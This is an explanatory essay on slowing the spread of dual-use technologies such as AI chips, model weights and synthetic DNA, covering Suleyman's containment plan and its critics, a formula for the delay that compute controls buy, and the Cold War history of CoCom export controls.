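# Policy options for slowing the spread of powerful dual-use technologies

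## What does it mean to slow the spread of a dual-use technology?

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and warheads. A machine that prints DNA for medical research can also print the genes of a virus, and an AI model that tutors a chemistry student may also help someone else make a poison. For decades governments have tried to keep the good uses of such technologies while denying the bad ones to certain people and countries, and AI is now the main case. The tools they use, and those critics now urge them to adopt, include export controls, licences, treaties, taxes and public campaigns.

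Diffusion means the spread of a technology to more users, firms and countries by any route, including sale, imitation, teaching and theft. Proliferation is the narrower term for the diffusion of a dangerous capability to actors whom others want to keep from having it. A hospital buying a DNA synthesiser is an example of diffusion. If a doomsday cult buys the same model, that is also proliferation, though the two sales may look identical on paper. Governments usually want diffusion, at least at home. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, suggests that the AI race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. A state can therefore promote a technology to all its own businesses while trying to keep it out of a rival's.

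In this field, "containment" is the term used by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) defines it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A passage from the book, reprinted by Rowe (2025) in *From the Page*, adds that it can mean preventing a technology from proliferating in the first place. The word comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan proposed to contain the Soviet Union. Suleyman told Axios, for *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), that he does not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary, but that controlling it needs a plan as long and broad as the Cold War one. His definition is broad enough to cover both monitoring a technology and closing it down, though a government might manage the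 first without coming close to the second.

### Stopping, delaying, shaping

People who argue about restraint often have different aims. Some want to stop a technology, so that nobody has it. This rarely happens, but governments did ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, attributes the ban partly to cheaper and safer substitutes.

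Others want delay, the extra time that a measure adds before a given actor reaches a given capability. Suppose country A has a capability now, and export controls mean that country B will reach it in five years instead of three. B's delay is two years, and A's lead over B grows from three years to five. If the lost sales also set A's own firms back a year on the next generation of the technology, A's lead in that generation grows by less than B's delay.

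The remaining aim is to shape how people use a technology they already have or soon will have. The European Union's AI Act mostly serves this aim. It prohibits some uses and puts "high-risk" ones under closer oversight.

An effort to slow a technology can begin as a halt to research and become a set of rules for using the technology. In the 1970s, biologists learned to cut and splice genes, became alarmed, and declared a moratorium on their own research. As the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) recounts in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, they met at Asilomar in 1975 and concluded that the work posed no risk of spreading on its own if they kept to carefully chosen laboratory constructs.

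The objection that others will get a technology anyway is a good one against trying to stop it, but not against trying to delay it by, say, three years. Even a successful delay does not show whether those who already have the technology use it well. Suleyman mostly disclaims the aim of stopping technology. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he writes that containment seeks "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". A reviewer for Diplomatic Courier, in *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, also reads him as rejecting both a complete halt and leaving the technology unchecked.

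### What actually spreads

A technology consists of equipment, materials, software, data, know-how and people, which move at very different speeds.

Equipment is the easiest to watch, at least while it is expensive and few firms make it. For AI, the key equipment is the chips that supply compute, the computing power used to train or run models. Suleyman estimated in 2024 that the compute used for large models had grown a billionfold in a decade. Anyone training a leading model therefore needs chips in bulk, and making them takes specialised machines and knowledge that only a few suppliers have. But equipment gets cheaper. Suleyman and Bhaskar say that a benchtop DNA synthesiser costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits in a garage.

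Some materials are harder to obtain than others. No terrorist has ever obtained the fissile material for a nuclear bomb, which Esvelt credits to many nations working together to prevent it. Synthetic DNA can be ordered by mail, and its price has fallen exponentially. Some suppliers screen their orders and customers for hazards, but Esvelt easily found others that presumably don't.

Software and data cost almost nothing to copy, and no one can recall the copies. In AI, the crucial files are the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model can do. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, interviewer Rob Wiblin remarked that a developer who has given out the weights has given up control over them. Suleyman did not think the open models of 2023 had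 materially raised the risk of catastrophe, but he worried that models several generations later might give small groups the powers of a state. He acknowledged that heading a well-funded AI company gave him a conflict of interest.

In biology the comparable file is a genome sequence. Once scientists had published that of the 1918 influenza virus, Esvelt points out, more people could make the virus than had the authority to launch a nuclear weapon. (Existing immunity makes a new pandemic from that strain unlikely.)

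Know-how spreads more slowly because much of it is tacit, and people learn it by doing laboratory work rather than by reading papers. By Esvelt's rough estimate, other laboratories reproduce a typical advance from a cutting-edge biology laboratory within a year and adapt it to new purposes within three, while undergraduates can reproduce it after five years and high-school students after twelve or thirteen. Detailed protocols shorten these times, since researchers write them so that others can do the work without the tacit knowledge.

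Know-how also spreads when skilled people move. Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist, joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and began its biological weapons programme three years later. Esvelt estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could now follow the simplest instructions for assembling a virus.

A would-be user needs all the ingredients of a technology at once, so the hardest one to get determines how quickly the technology spreads. A policy can slow the spread by keeping that ingredient scarce, but it can fail suddenly if someone publishes the ingredient.

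### Why Suleyman thinks containment looks impossible, and must be possible

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue from history that almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. Suleyman's 2024 essay drops the "almost". Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in the eight years after he built his first practical automobile; a little over a century later, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Inventors also lose control of what they make, as Alfred Nobel did with the explosives he meant for mines and railways.

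He adds four features of the coming "wave", by which he means AI and synthetic biology together, to this general tendency. These technologies are omni-use, serving almost any purpose. They undergo hyper-evolution, improving faster than rules can be updated. Their effects are asymmetric, so a small group can do damage far out of proportion to its size. They are also increasingly autonomous, acting with less human oversight.

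Incentives also make these technologies hard to contain. States fear falling behind one another, the financial rewards are huge, and researchers share their findings openly. He thinks regulation is necessary, but regulators prepare for what they can anticipate, and no rule stops a government from wanting the technology it is trying to restrict. Nation-states would have to do most of the containing, and he expects the same technologies to weaken them through misinformation, lost jobs and new forms of violence.

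The historical argument that foundational technologies always spread is weaker than it sounds. People call a technology foundational only once it has spread, so a list of foundational technologies leaves out those that didn't. Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. Suleyman calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception", citing the thousands of warheads still deployed and the long record of accidents and close calls. But danger in the hands of those who hold the weapons isn't evidence that warheads have spread as printing presses did. Even if foundational technologies always spread eventually, that doesn't rule out delaying them. The argument from incentives doesn't depend on this history and is harder to answer.

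The case that containment *must* be possible rests on what Suleyman calls the dilemma. If the technologies spread unchecked, somebody may eventually use them for an engineered pandemic or a crippling cyberattack. Governments that fear this may resort to total surveillance. Giving up on new technology would not solve the problem either, he argues, because stagnant societies lose the capacity to solve their problems and tend to collapse. He describes a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia, and containment is his name for staying on it. The "must" expresses a need, which is no evidence that containment is possible. Suleyman does not really pretend otherwise, and writes that there is nothing he wants more than "to be proven wrong here".

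His plan has ten steps, which work outward from code and DNA to international treaties:

1. **Technical safety:** governments and companies pay for far more safety engineering, in an "Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety".
2. **Audits:** developers open their systems to checks that the safety measures work as intended.
3. **Choke points:** governments use the places where a few suppliers dominate, advanced chips above all, to slow development and buy time.
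4. **Makers:** critics stop writing op-eds and help to build the technology, with controls in it from the start.
5. **Businesses:** companies adopt forms of ownership and governance that set a social purpose beside profit.
6. **Government:** states build technology themselves, license the most capable systems, and shift taxes from labour towards capital, with a tax on automation among the changes.
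7. **Alliances:** countries negotiate this generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty, with common limits and a body to audit them.
8. **Culture:** developers admit failures openly, so that others can learn from them quickly.
9. **Movements:** the public organises and puts pressure on everyone above.
10. **Coherence:** all the parties make the other nine steps reinforce one another.

Of these steps, only choke points have the stated purpose of buying time. Licences and treaties could also delay a technology, depending on what they forbid. Most of the others shape how it is used, or are meant to create conditions in which someone might agree to restraint.

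### Why anyone would want delay

If a technology will arrive regardless, a few extra years may look like a poor prize. Esvelt gives the clearest reasons for wanting them.

In 2022, when he wrote, nobody knew of a virus that could credibly start a new pandemic, but well-meaning research projects were trying to find such viruses and publish them. Once one succeeded, he estimated, more than 1,000 people could assemble the virus without original research. Viruses spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines. The threat of retaliation may restrain a state, and to some degree an extremist who wants concessions, but it doesn't deter a zealot who wants mass death. With no way to block or deter such an attack, the only option left is to keep the blueprints and the DNA out of reach for as long as possible.

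So he puts delay first, followed by detection and defence. Once all three are in place, it matters much less who has the blueprint for a pandemic virus. To delay misuse, he proposes a treaty against the experiments that identify such viruses, liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophic outcomes, and screening of all DNA orders, which he thinks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. For detection, laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in their samples, without looking for anything in particular, to find any threat that is spreading exponentially. Defence would include reliable respirators for essential workers, sturdier supply chains, and germicidal lamps that he says could remove over 90 per cent of pathogens from air and surfaces within seconds.

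On this account, the value of delay depends on how people use the time. Suppose a dangerous capability would reach people who would misuse it in six years, but defences against it will take nine. A three-year delay would close the gap, while a one-year delay would only shorten the period of exposure to two years. If nobody is building defences, no finite delay would close the gap. A government may also want delay simply to keep a lead over a rival, in which case the value of delay is calculated differently.

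Esvelt's case is also a favourable one, and it may not carry over to AI. A ranked list of pandemic viruses has few valuable uses, whereas chips and general-purpose models have many, so people lose more when those are withheld. Esvelt can also name the defences he is waiting for, which nobody can yet do with confidence for the most advanced AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman wrote that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a "reassuring answer" to how one guarantees its safety. An answer might emerge with time, but nobody knows how long that would take.

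### The trouble with "we"

In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs argue that Suleyman's book is much stronger on the problem than on solutions. By their count, three-quarters of it makes a compelling case that containment is not possible. They find many of its remedies "deeply naive and unrealistic", and their main example is the Apollo programme for safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon, which was a daunting engineering problem, and lifting people out of poverty, where people disagree about what would even count as a solution. They think AI safety across many countries is more like the poverty problem. They are less critical of the steps on government and alliances, since European and American legislators have begun to act on something like them, but they doubt that either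 power could set rules for the world. They even wonder whether Suleyman shares the "pessimism aversion", or habit of looking away from dark conclusions, that he criticises in others.

Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, reaches a similar verdict in his review of *The Coming Wave* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, although he thinks the book overstates the threat. He calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved.

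Mitcham and Fuchs's sharpest point is that when Suleyman says what "we" need to do, "we" variously means Suleyman and his co-author, AI researchers, scientists in general, the West and the whole of humanity. No unified "we" exists to take the book's ten steps. Suleyman anticipated this objection, conceding in the book that there is "no functional 'we'" and answering "let's build one." That reply is honest, but it makes the plan depend on something at least as hard to achieve as anything in it. In 2025 he was still writing that all of humanity had to work on containment together, and that developers of less safe systems might meanwhile move faster and operate more freely.

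But the objection is stronger against some steps than others. A treaty requires rivals to agree, and a change of culture requires nearly everyone in the field to go along. Export controls on chips require only the governments of the few countries where the suppliers are based, and a company can decide by itself not to publish a model's weights.

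## How can one judge whether a restraint will work?

A company or a small group of governments can impose some restraints without anyone else's agreement, but those restraints may not work. To judge a restraint, it helps to ask whether anyone can enforce it, whether those who must enforce it think doing so is worthwhile, how much delay it causes, and how the target would have fared without it.

### Feasible and desirable

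Researchers at the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) have proposed a framework that applies to most of the measures in this field. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) call a control feasible if it has a reasonable chance of preventing misuse without serious practical problems, such as expense or difficulty checking compliance. It is desirable if it reduces security risks without needless harm to military, economic, political and technical interests.

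Past American policy can be sorted into four approaches. In unilateral access denial, the United States tries to keep a technology to itself, as some Americans hoped to do with nuclear weapons after the Second World War. In "allies versus adversaries", it shares with friends and withholds from rivals, as it did through CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls during the Cold War. In "suppliers against seekers", the countries that can sell a dangerous technology, including rivals, agree on who should not get it. In cooperative management, countries can have the technology if they accept rules on its use and checks on their compliance.

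Each approach needs different participants. Unilateral denial quickly stops working once a second country has the technology. Withholding the technology from adversaries requires a significant lead and allies who agree that keeping the lead is worth the lost trade. A suppliers' arrangement fails if a rival supplier stays outside, even if its product isn't the best available.

According to the paper, denial has "slowed but rarely stopped" determined proliferators, while cooperative management has been formally weaker but more durable. Denial can also lead the target to develop the technology itself. For example, the paper argues that American limits on missile technology in the 1990s helped create India's now robust aerospace industry.

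Whether a control is feasible depends mainly on three features of the technology. The first is what it consists of. Hardware with a scarce component is easier to control than software, because customs officers can stop physical shipments but not files. The second is how hard it is to make, including the factories, test facilities and skilled people it requires. The third is how far it has already spread. Early on, few people have the technology, but nobody knows what it will be good for, so a control may prevent useful applications. Later the risks are clearer, but too many people have the technology for a control to work.

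Whether a restraint is desirable depends on four more considerations. The first is the size of the civilian market, since a large one makes a control expensive and gives firms a reason to evade it. The second is the kind of disruption the technology could cause. A technology that makes a surprise attack easier has fewer defenders than one that might also help to verify a treaty. The third is the balance of power among the governments, companies and scientists with a stake, because people who dislike a rule and can ignore it probably will. The fourth is scientific promise, as there may be little reason to restrict a technology that can't do what its promoters claim.

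Gallagher and colleagues rated five technologies on whether controls that work by denial would be feasible and desirable. They judged controls on computer vision, the software that interprets images, desirable but not feasible, because it is largely intangible and already widespread. They judged controls on quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation and timing equipment feasible but not desirable. The United States could restrict parts of these technologies for a while, but the danger wasn't clear enough to justify the losses. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, were the only technology for which controls were both feasible and desirable, and only when the aim is to limit how many countries have them. China and Russia already have advanced programmes, so denial would come too late to hold them back. Even the case for limiting the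 spread to other countries is shaky, because the leading countries would have to cooperate as suppliers and relations between them are poor.

The paper calls these placements subjective. It takes the viewpoint of a US security official and covers technologies chosen partly because people already wanted to control them, so one pass in five is weak evidence about technologies in general. The hypersonics case still shows that the same control can pass or fail depending on whom the government wants to stop.

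They also thought that the most powerful stakeholders would consider AI neither feasible nor desirable to control, which would put it in the empty corner of the chart. That was in June 2023, eight months after the United States moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two facts are easier to reconcile if one treats AI as several technologies.

### Chips, weights and know-how

Restricting chips is relatively feasible because they are physical objects and few suppliers can make them or the lithography machines that print their circuits. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says a simpler way to make chips is unlikely to emerge in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.) He thinks tracking new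 chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Foreign customers can also use chips without importing them, by renting access over the internet. Desirability is the harder question, because the civilian market for chips is enormous, so restrictions reduce sellers' revenue and give buyers a reason to fund their own chip industry.

Whether a restraint on a model's weights will work depends almost entirely on whether the developer has released them. Before release, the weights are stored on one company's servers, and anyone who wants an equivalent model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, to train it. After release, a few GPUs are enough to run the model. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that even if every copy of a dangerous model were gone, a government might have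 no way to prove it to its rivals.

Withholding a model's weights means giving up less than withholding chips does. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developer can still let customers query the model remotely, charge them for it and add safeguards. But outside researchers are less able to examine the model, and a spy may still steal the weights.

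It is harder to judge whether restraints on know-how will work. Governments cannot confiscate ideas, and Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. But companies can keep ideas private for a time. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues write that such knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change companies.

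AI developers' secrets seem to have some value. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that, among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. But two models from the same company can differ about fortyfold in efficiency, so much of the variation may come from specialisation or trial and error rather than from methods a company could keep secret. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government can in principle keep track of them. A government that also turns away foreign students and scientists may damage its own research for little gain in security.

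Chips, model weights and know-how can also substitute for one another. A country short of chips can partly compensate with better algorithms, and a country that can download a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Chip controls therefore become less effective over time, and one can estimate how quickly.

### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose training a model with some capability, such as finding flaws in software, takes a certain amount of compute today. Better methods reduce that amount by a factor of *g* every year, and the target's own compute grows by a factor of *s*. The ratio of the compute the target needs to the compute it has therefore falls by a factor of *g* × *s* a year.

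Now a control cuts the target's compute to 1/*k* of what it would have been, without changing its rate of growth. The gap becomes *k* times as wide. The delay is the number of years it takes for repeated multiplication by *g* × *s* to reach *k*:

delay in years = ln *k* / ln(*g* × *s*)

For instance, if *g* is 3, the target's compute stays constant (*s* = 1) and the control removes eight-ninths of it (*k* = 9), the delay is two years, because 3 × 3 = 9. The delay doesn't depend on how far off the capability was, provided the target didn't already have it.

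| Delay in years | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cut to a tenth, no growth (*k* = 10, *s* = 1) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Compute cut to a hundredth, no growth (*k* = 100, *s* = 1) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Compute cut to a tenth, fivefold yearly growth (*k* = 10, *s* = 5) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Cutting a target's compute to a tenth of its original level delays it by somewhere between six months and two years. A government that wants to double the delay has to square the remaining fraction, cutting compute to a hundredth. Smuggling that brings the target's compute from a hundredth back up to a tenth halves the delay.

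The fivefold growth in the bottom row is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* figure for the largest training runs. A target under strict controls would probably not match that rate, but even with a fixed budget, its *s* is above 1 if it can buy newer chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning GPUs doubles about every two years. At *g* = 3, this improvement alone would shorten the 2.1 years to 1.6.

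### How fast does the requirement fall?

Nobody knows *g* well. The long-standing estimate of about 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and others, which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and leaves out the later training that has since become much more important.

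Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about 6. Because tests soon become too easy to tell good models apart, they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using models that had been tested on several of the same benchmarks. They then estimated how much extra compute improves capability when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods.

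The weak point is the estimate of the gains from compute. It rests on twelve models in three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Two families imply a *g* of 4 or 5, the newest implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. An alternative estimate, based on the models with the best algorithms at each date, gave a central figure of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

A simpler method gives higher estimates. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Allowing for other evidence, he estimates a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

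Part of the difference is in what they measure. Scher measures how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Followers know that it is possible, and they can use distillation, training their own models on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models to isolate the relationship between compute and capability. Scher includes them because real followers will use them, and his choice seems better for a question about proliferation.

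Scher's numbers are less reliable, though. One score threshold yields a fall of 30,000-fold a year, which is not credible. A critic commenting on the full text of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work at length on a problem before answering, also shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the two made fairly close forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall in the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model, and the critic forecast about thirteenfold.

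Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that surveys these estimates, gives a best guess of 10 for *g*, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Its author admits that the answer might change from day to day. If a target's compute is cut to a tenth and doesn't grow, that interval implies a delay of seven months to 3.3 years. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, where *g* is 1, a target whose compute never grew would never reach the delayed capability.

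### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that better methods help everyone equally, whatever the size of their training runs, but there is some evidence against this. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If the best improvements help mainly in large training runs, a target with little compute gets a smaller *g*, and the control lasts longer than the table suggests. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models this possibility, adds that developers with little compute might find methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

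Efficiency gains have been large for modest capabilities. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a low score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The need for large amounts of compute is therefore unlikely to keep older capabilities scarce.

Real controls tend to slow the growth of the target's compute as well as reduce the amount it has. The delay is then longer for capabilities that are further off. If a capability needs 100 times the target's present compute and *g* is 3, a target whose compute grows fivefold a year reaches it in 1.7 years. If a control holds that growth to twofold, the target takes 2.6 years. For a capability that needs 10,000 times the present compute, both times double, and so does the delay. A target that builds its own chip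 industry can raise its growth rate again, and AI systems that do AI research might raise *g*.

None of this arithmetic matters once a developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

The formula also leaves out the chips needed to run a model once someone has it. Scher thinks the expense of running a model matters little for catastrophic risk, and cites research in which AI-developed cyber exploits cost about $24 per success. That seems right for a criminal, but a country that wants millions of people to use AI every day needs a great many chips long after it has trained the model. A chip control might therefore limit how much AI a rival can use even after it has stopped limiting what the rival's best model can do.

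### Access to a capability and the lead

When the requirements for an existing capability fall, more people can obtain it, but the leaders do not necessarily lose their lead. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, by which a given level of performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, by which a given budget buys better performance. Training a program to recognise pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same progress lets the biggest spenders build more capable systems, so they usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Smaller companies and eventually individuals follow.

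Mertens and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. A chip control could therefore preserve a lead for years without keeping any particular capability from the target for long. That may count as success if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but not if the aim is to stop anyone from designing a pathogen.

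Pilz and colleagues note that followers catch up with leading developers on tasks where performance nears a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy two decades ago, and further progress hardly matters. Where there is still room to improve, leading developers could use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to warn governments and build defences with their better models. But a better model doesn't guarantee a better defence, since finding a cure for a toxic agent may be harder than designing the agent.

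### What would have happened otherwise?

Even knowing *g* precisely wouldn't be enough to judge whether a control had worked, because *k* depends on how much compute the target would have had without the control, which nobody can observe. Suppose two analysts agree that a country under export controls has 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of compute equal to one of Nvidia's H100 chips. One thinks the country would otherwise have had 200,000, which makes *k* 2, and the other thinks it would have had a million, which makes *k* 10. With *g* at 6 and no growth, the first analyst would credit the control with about five months of delay and the second with about fifteen.

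The outcome gives only limited evidence of whether a control worked. If the target falls behind, supporters credit the control, while sceptics blame bad management or a shortage of capital. If it catches up, sceptics call the control a failure, and supporters reply that it would have caught up sooner without it. It is also hard to tell which drawbacks controls caused, since India, for example, might have built its aerospace industry without them.

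Estimates of *g* have a milder version of this problem. Nobody trained an enormous model with the methods of 2012, so researchers can't directly compare those methods with today's at large scale. They can at least compare them at small scale, whereas they can't rerun several years of trade with China without the export controls.

Analysts can narrow disagreement over whether a restraint worked by comparing the target with similar countries that faced no control. For controls on AI chips, they can also check whether chips cost more there than elsewhere and whether developers cut back their training runs soon after the rules changed. It would help most if officials wrote down beforehand how long a delay they expected and what they would count as failure. If they say only that they want to slow a rival down, almost any later outcome will be consistent with that goal.

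## What did export controls achieve before AI?

Western governments tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc for 45 years, and they have tried to keep nuclear technology from would-be nuclear powers for even longer. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that an export control should weaken the other country's military "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country that imposes it, including any loss of its own military strength (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). The effects on both countries are hard to measure, and several of the people who produced the best-known figures had a stake in the results.

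### How an export control works

A company that wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine abroad first checks its government's control list, which covers goods, software and technical know-how. The list sets technical thresholds, so a crude machine may need no licence while a more precise one of the same type does. Jones (2021) notes in *Trading Emerging Technologies* that most countries with export controls also have a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that the buyer wants for weapons of mass destruction or military use.

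If the company needs a licence, officials consider the destination, buyer and stated purpose, then approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The buyer usually states in writing how it will use the machine and promises not to pass it on, and an inspector may visit later to check that it is still there. The United States also publishes an Entity List of foreign firms, institutes and individuals that need a licence to buy American goods and technology. This check on the buyer is fairly easy to evade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites American officials who say that setting up a shell company to buy restricted technology takes days, while exposing it can take years.

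A licence for the first sale achieves little if the buyer can resell the machine freely. American law therefore still applies after the goods are exported, so a Swiss firm that wants to resell a controlled American machine to Iran needs permission from Washington. The law also covers some goods made in other countries. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, covers foreign goods whose makers relied on certain American technology or software, even if the goods contain no American parts.

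None of America's partners has anything like the foreign direct product rule. The rule works only while foreign manufacturers need American inputs, and it gives them a reason to find other suppliers. Lind and Mastanduno report that after the United States put extraterritorial restrictions on satellite technology, American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

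### CoCom and its growing list

The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the United States its first peacetime export controls, which it could use for national security, for foreign policy and to prevent shortages at home. French and British firms could have sold the same goods, so the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in the same year. Its members came to include Japan and most of NATO. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of computers, telecommunications systems, machine tools and other goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and a sister body did the same for China. The members never signed a treaty to formalize CoCom, because some governments did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

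CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. But a member could ask for an exception by arguing that an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach military users. During the détente of the 1970s, members sought thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

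Meanwhile CoCom's list of controlled goods tended to grow, partly because civilian and military industry overlap. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's American controls on China, which are that lists grow, goods leak and allies quarrel. In 1976 America's Bucy Report argued for controlling the know-how needed to design and make products, rather than the products themselves. The Pentagon then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, from computer networking to directed energy. By the 1980s the Pentagon was insisting on controls on personal computers that, as *The Economist* remarked, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

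Politics also lengthened the list of controlled goods. In 1979, trucks built with Western equipment at the Kama River plant carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan, and selling industrial machinery once considered harmless suddenly looked scandalous. Members of Congress who disliked détente publicised such cases, so officials found it safer to control too much than too little. American presidents also used controls to punish the Soviet Union for matters that had little to do with technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. The allies, who had agreed to a military embargo, objected to its use for other purposes.

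The allies' worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign companies, while European governments were pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviets. Margaret Thatcher complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts. The sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. The quarrel happened even though these countries were military allies facing a common enemy, and trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than a tenth of their total trade.

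### What leaked

The Soviet Union put enormous effort into getting round the embargo. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were doing this around the world. About sixty of them operated from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and another hundred from the embassy in Tokyo. They bribed customs officials, placed agents in Western firms and bought technology through dummy companies. They also got much legally, from published papers, conferences and scientific exchanges.

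In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that Soviet intelligence services had acquired about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, partly by open collection and partly by theft. This is a share of what the Soviets obtained, so it doesn't measure how much they wanted and failed to get. A government that relies on its intelligence services for three-quarters of such technology is probably having trouble buying it through ordinary trade.

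In the most famous leak, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned firm, broke CoCom's rules by selling Soviet buyers advanced computer-controlled milling equipment. The Leningrad shipyard used the equipment to make quieter submarine propellers, and American intelligence analysts discovered the new designs in 1987. Toshiba had refused the Soviets before, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government excused those sales by saying that its firms' machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limit and that CoCom "did not work very well".

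According to the Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), a $17 million sale of nine machine tools cut the distance at which the Americans could detect Soviet submarines from a hundred miles to about five, and the Pentagon expected to spend $30 billion to compensate. That comparison overstates the machines' effect by crediting them with all of the improvement, since a submarine's engines and gears make noise as well as its propeller. Still, a control on machine tools can't be judged by the percentage of shipments it stops, because nine machines were enough for one shipyard.

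### How much delay did CoCom cause?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA disclosed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The Pentagon later used the Farewell documents, which came from a source inside the KGB's Directorate T, to calculate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

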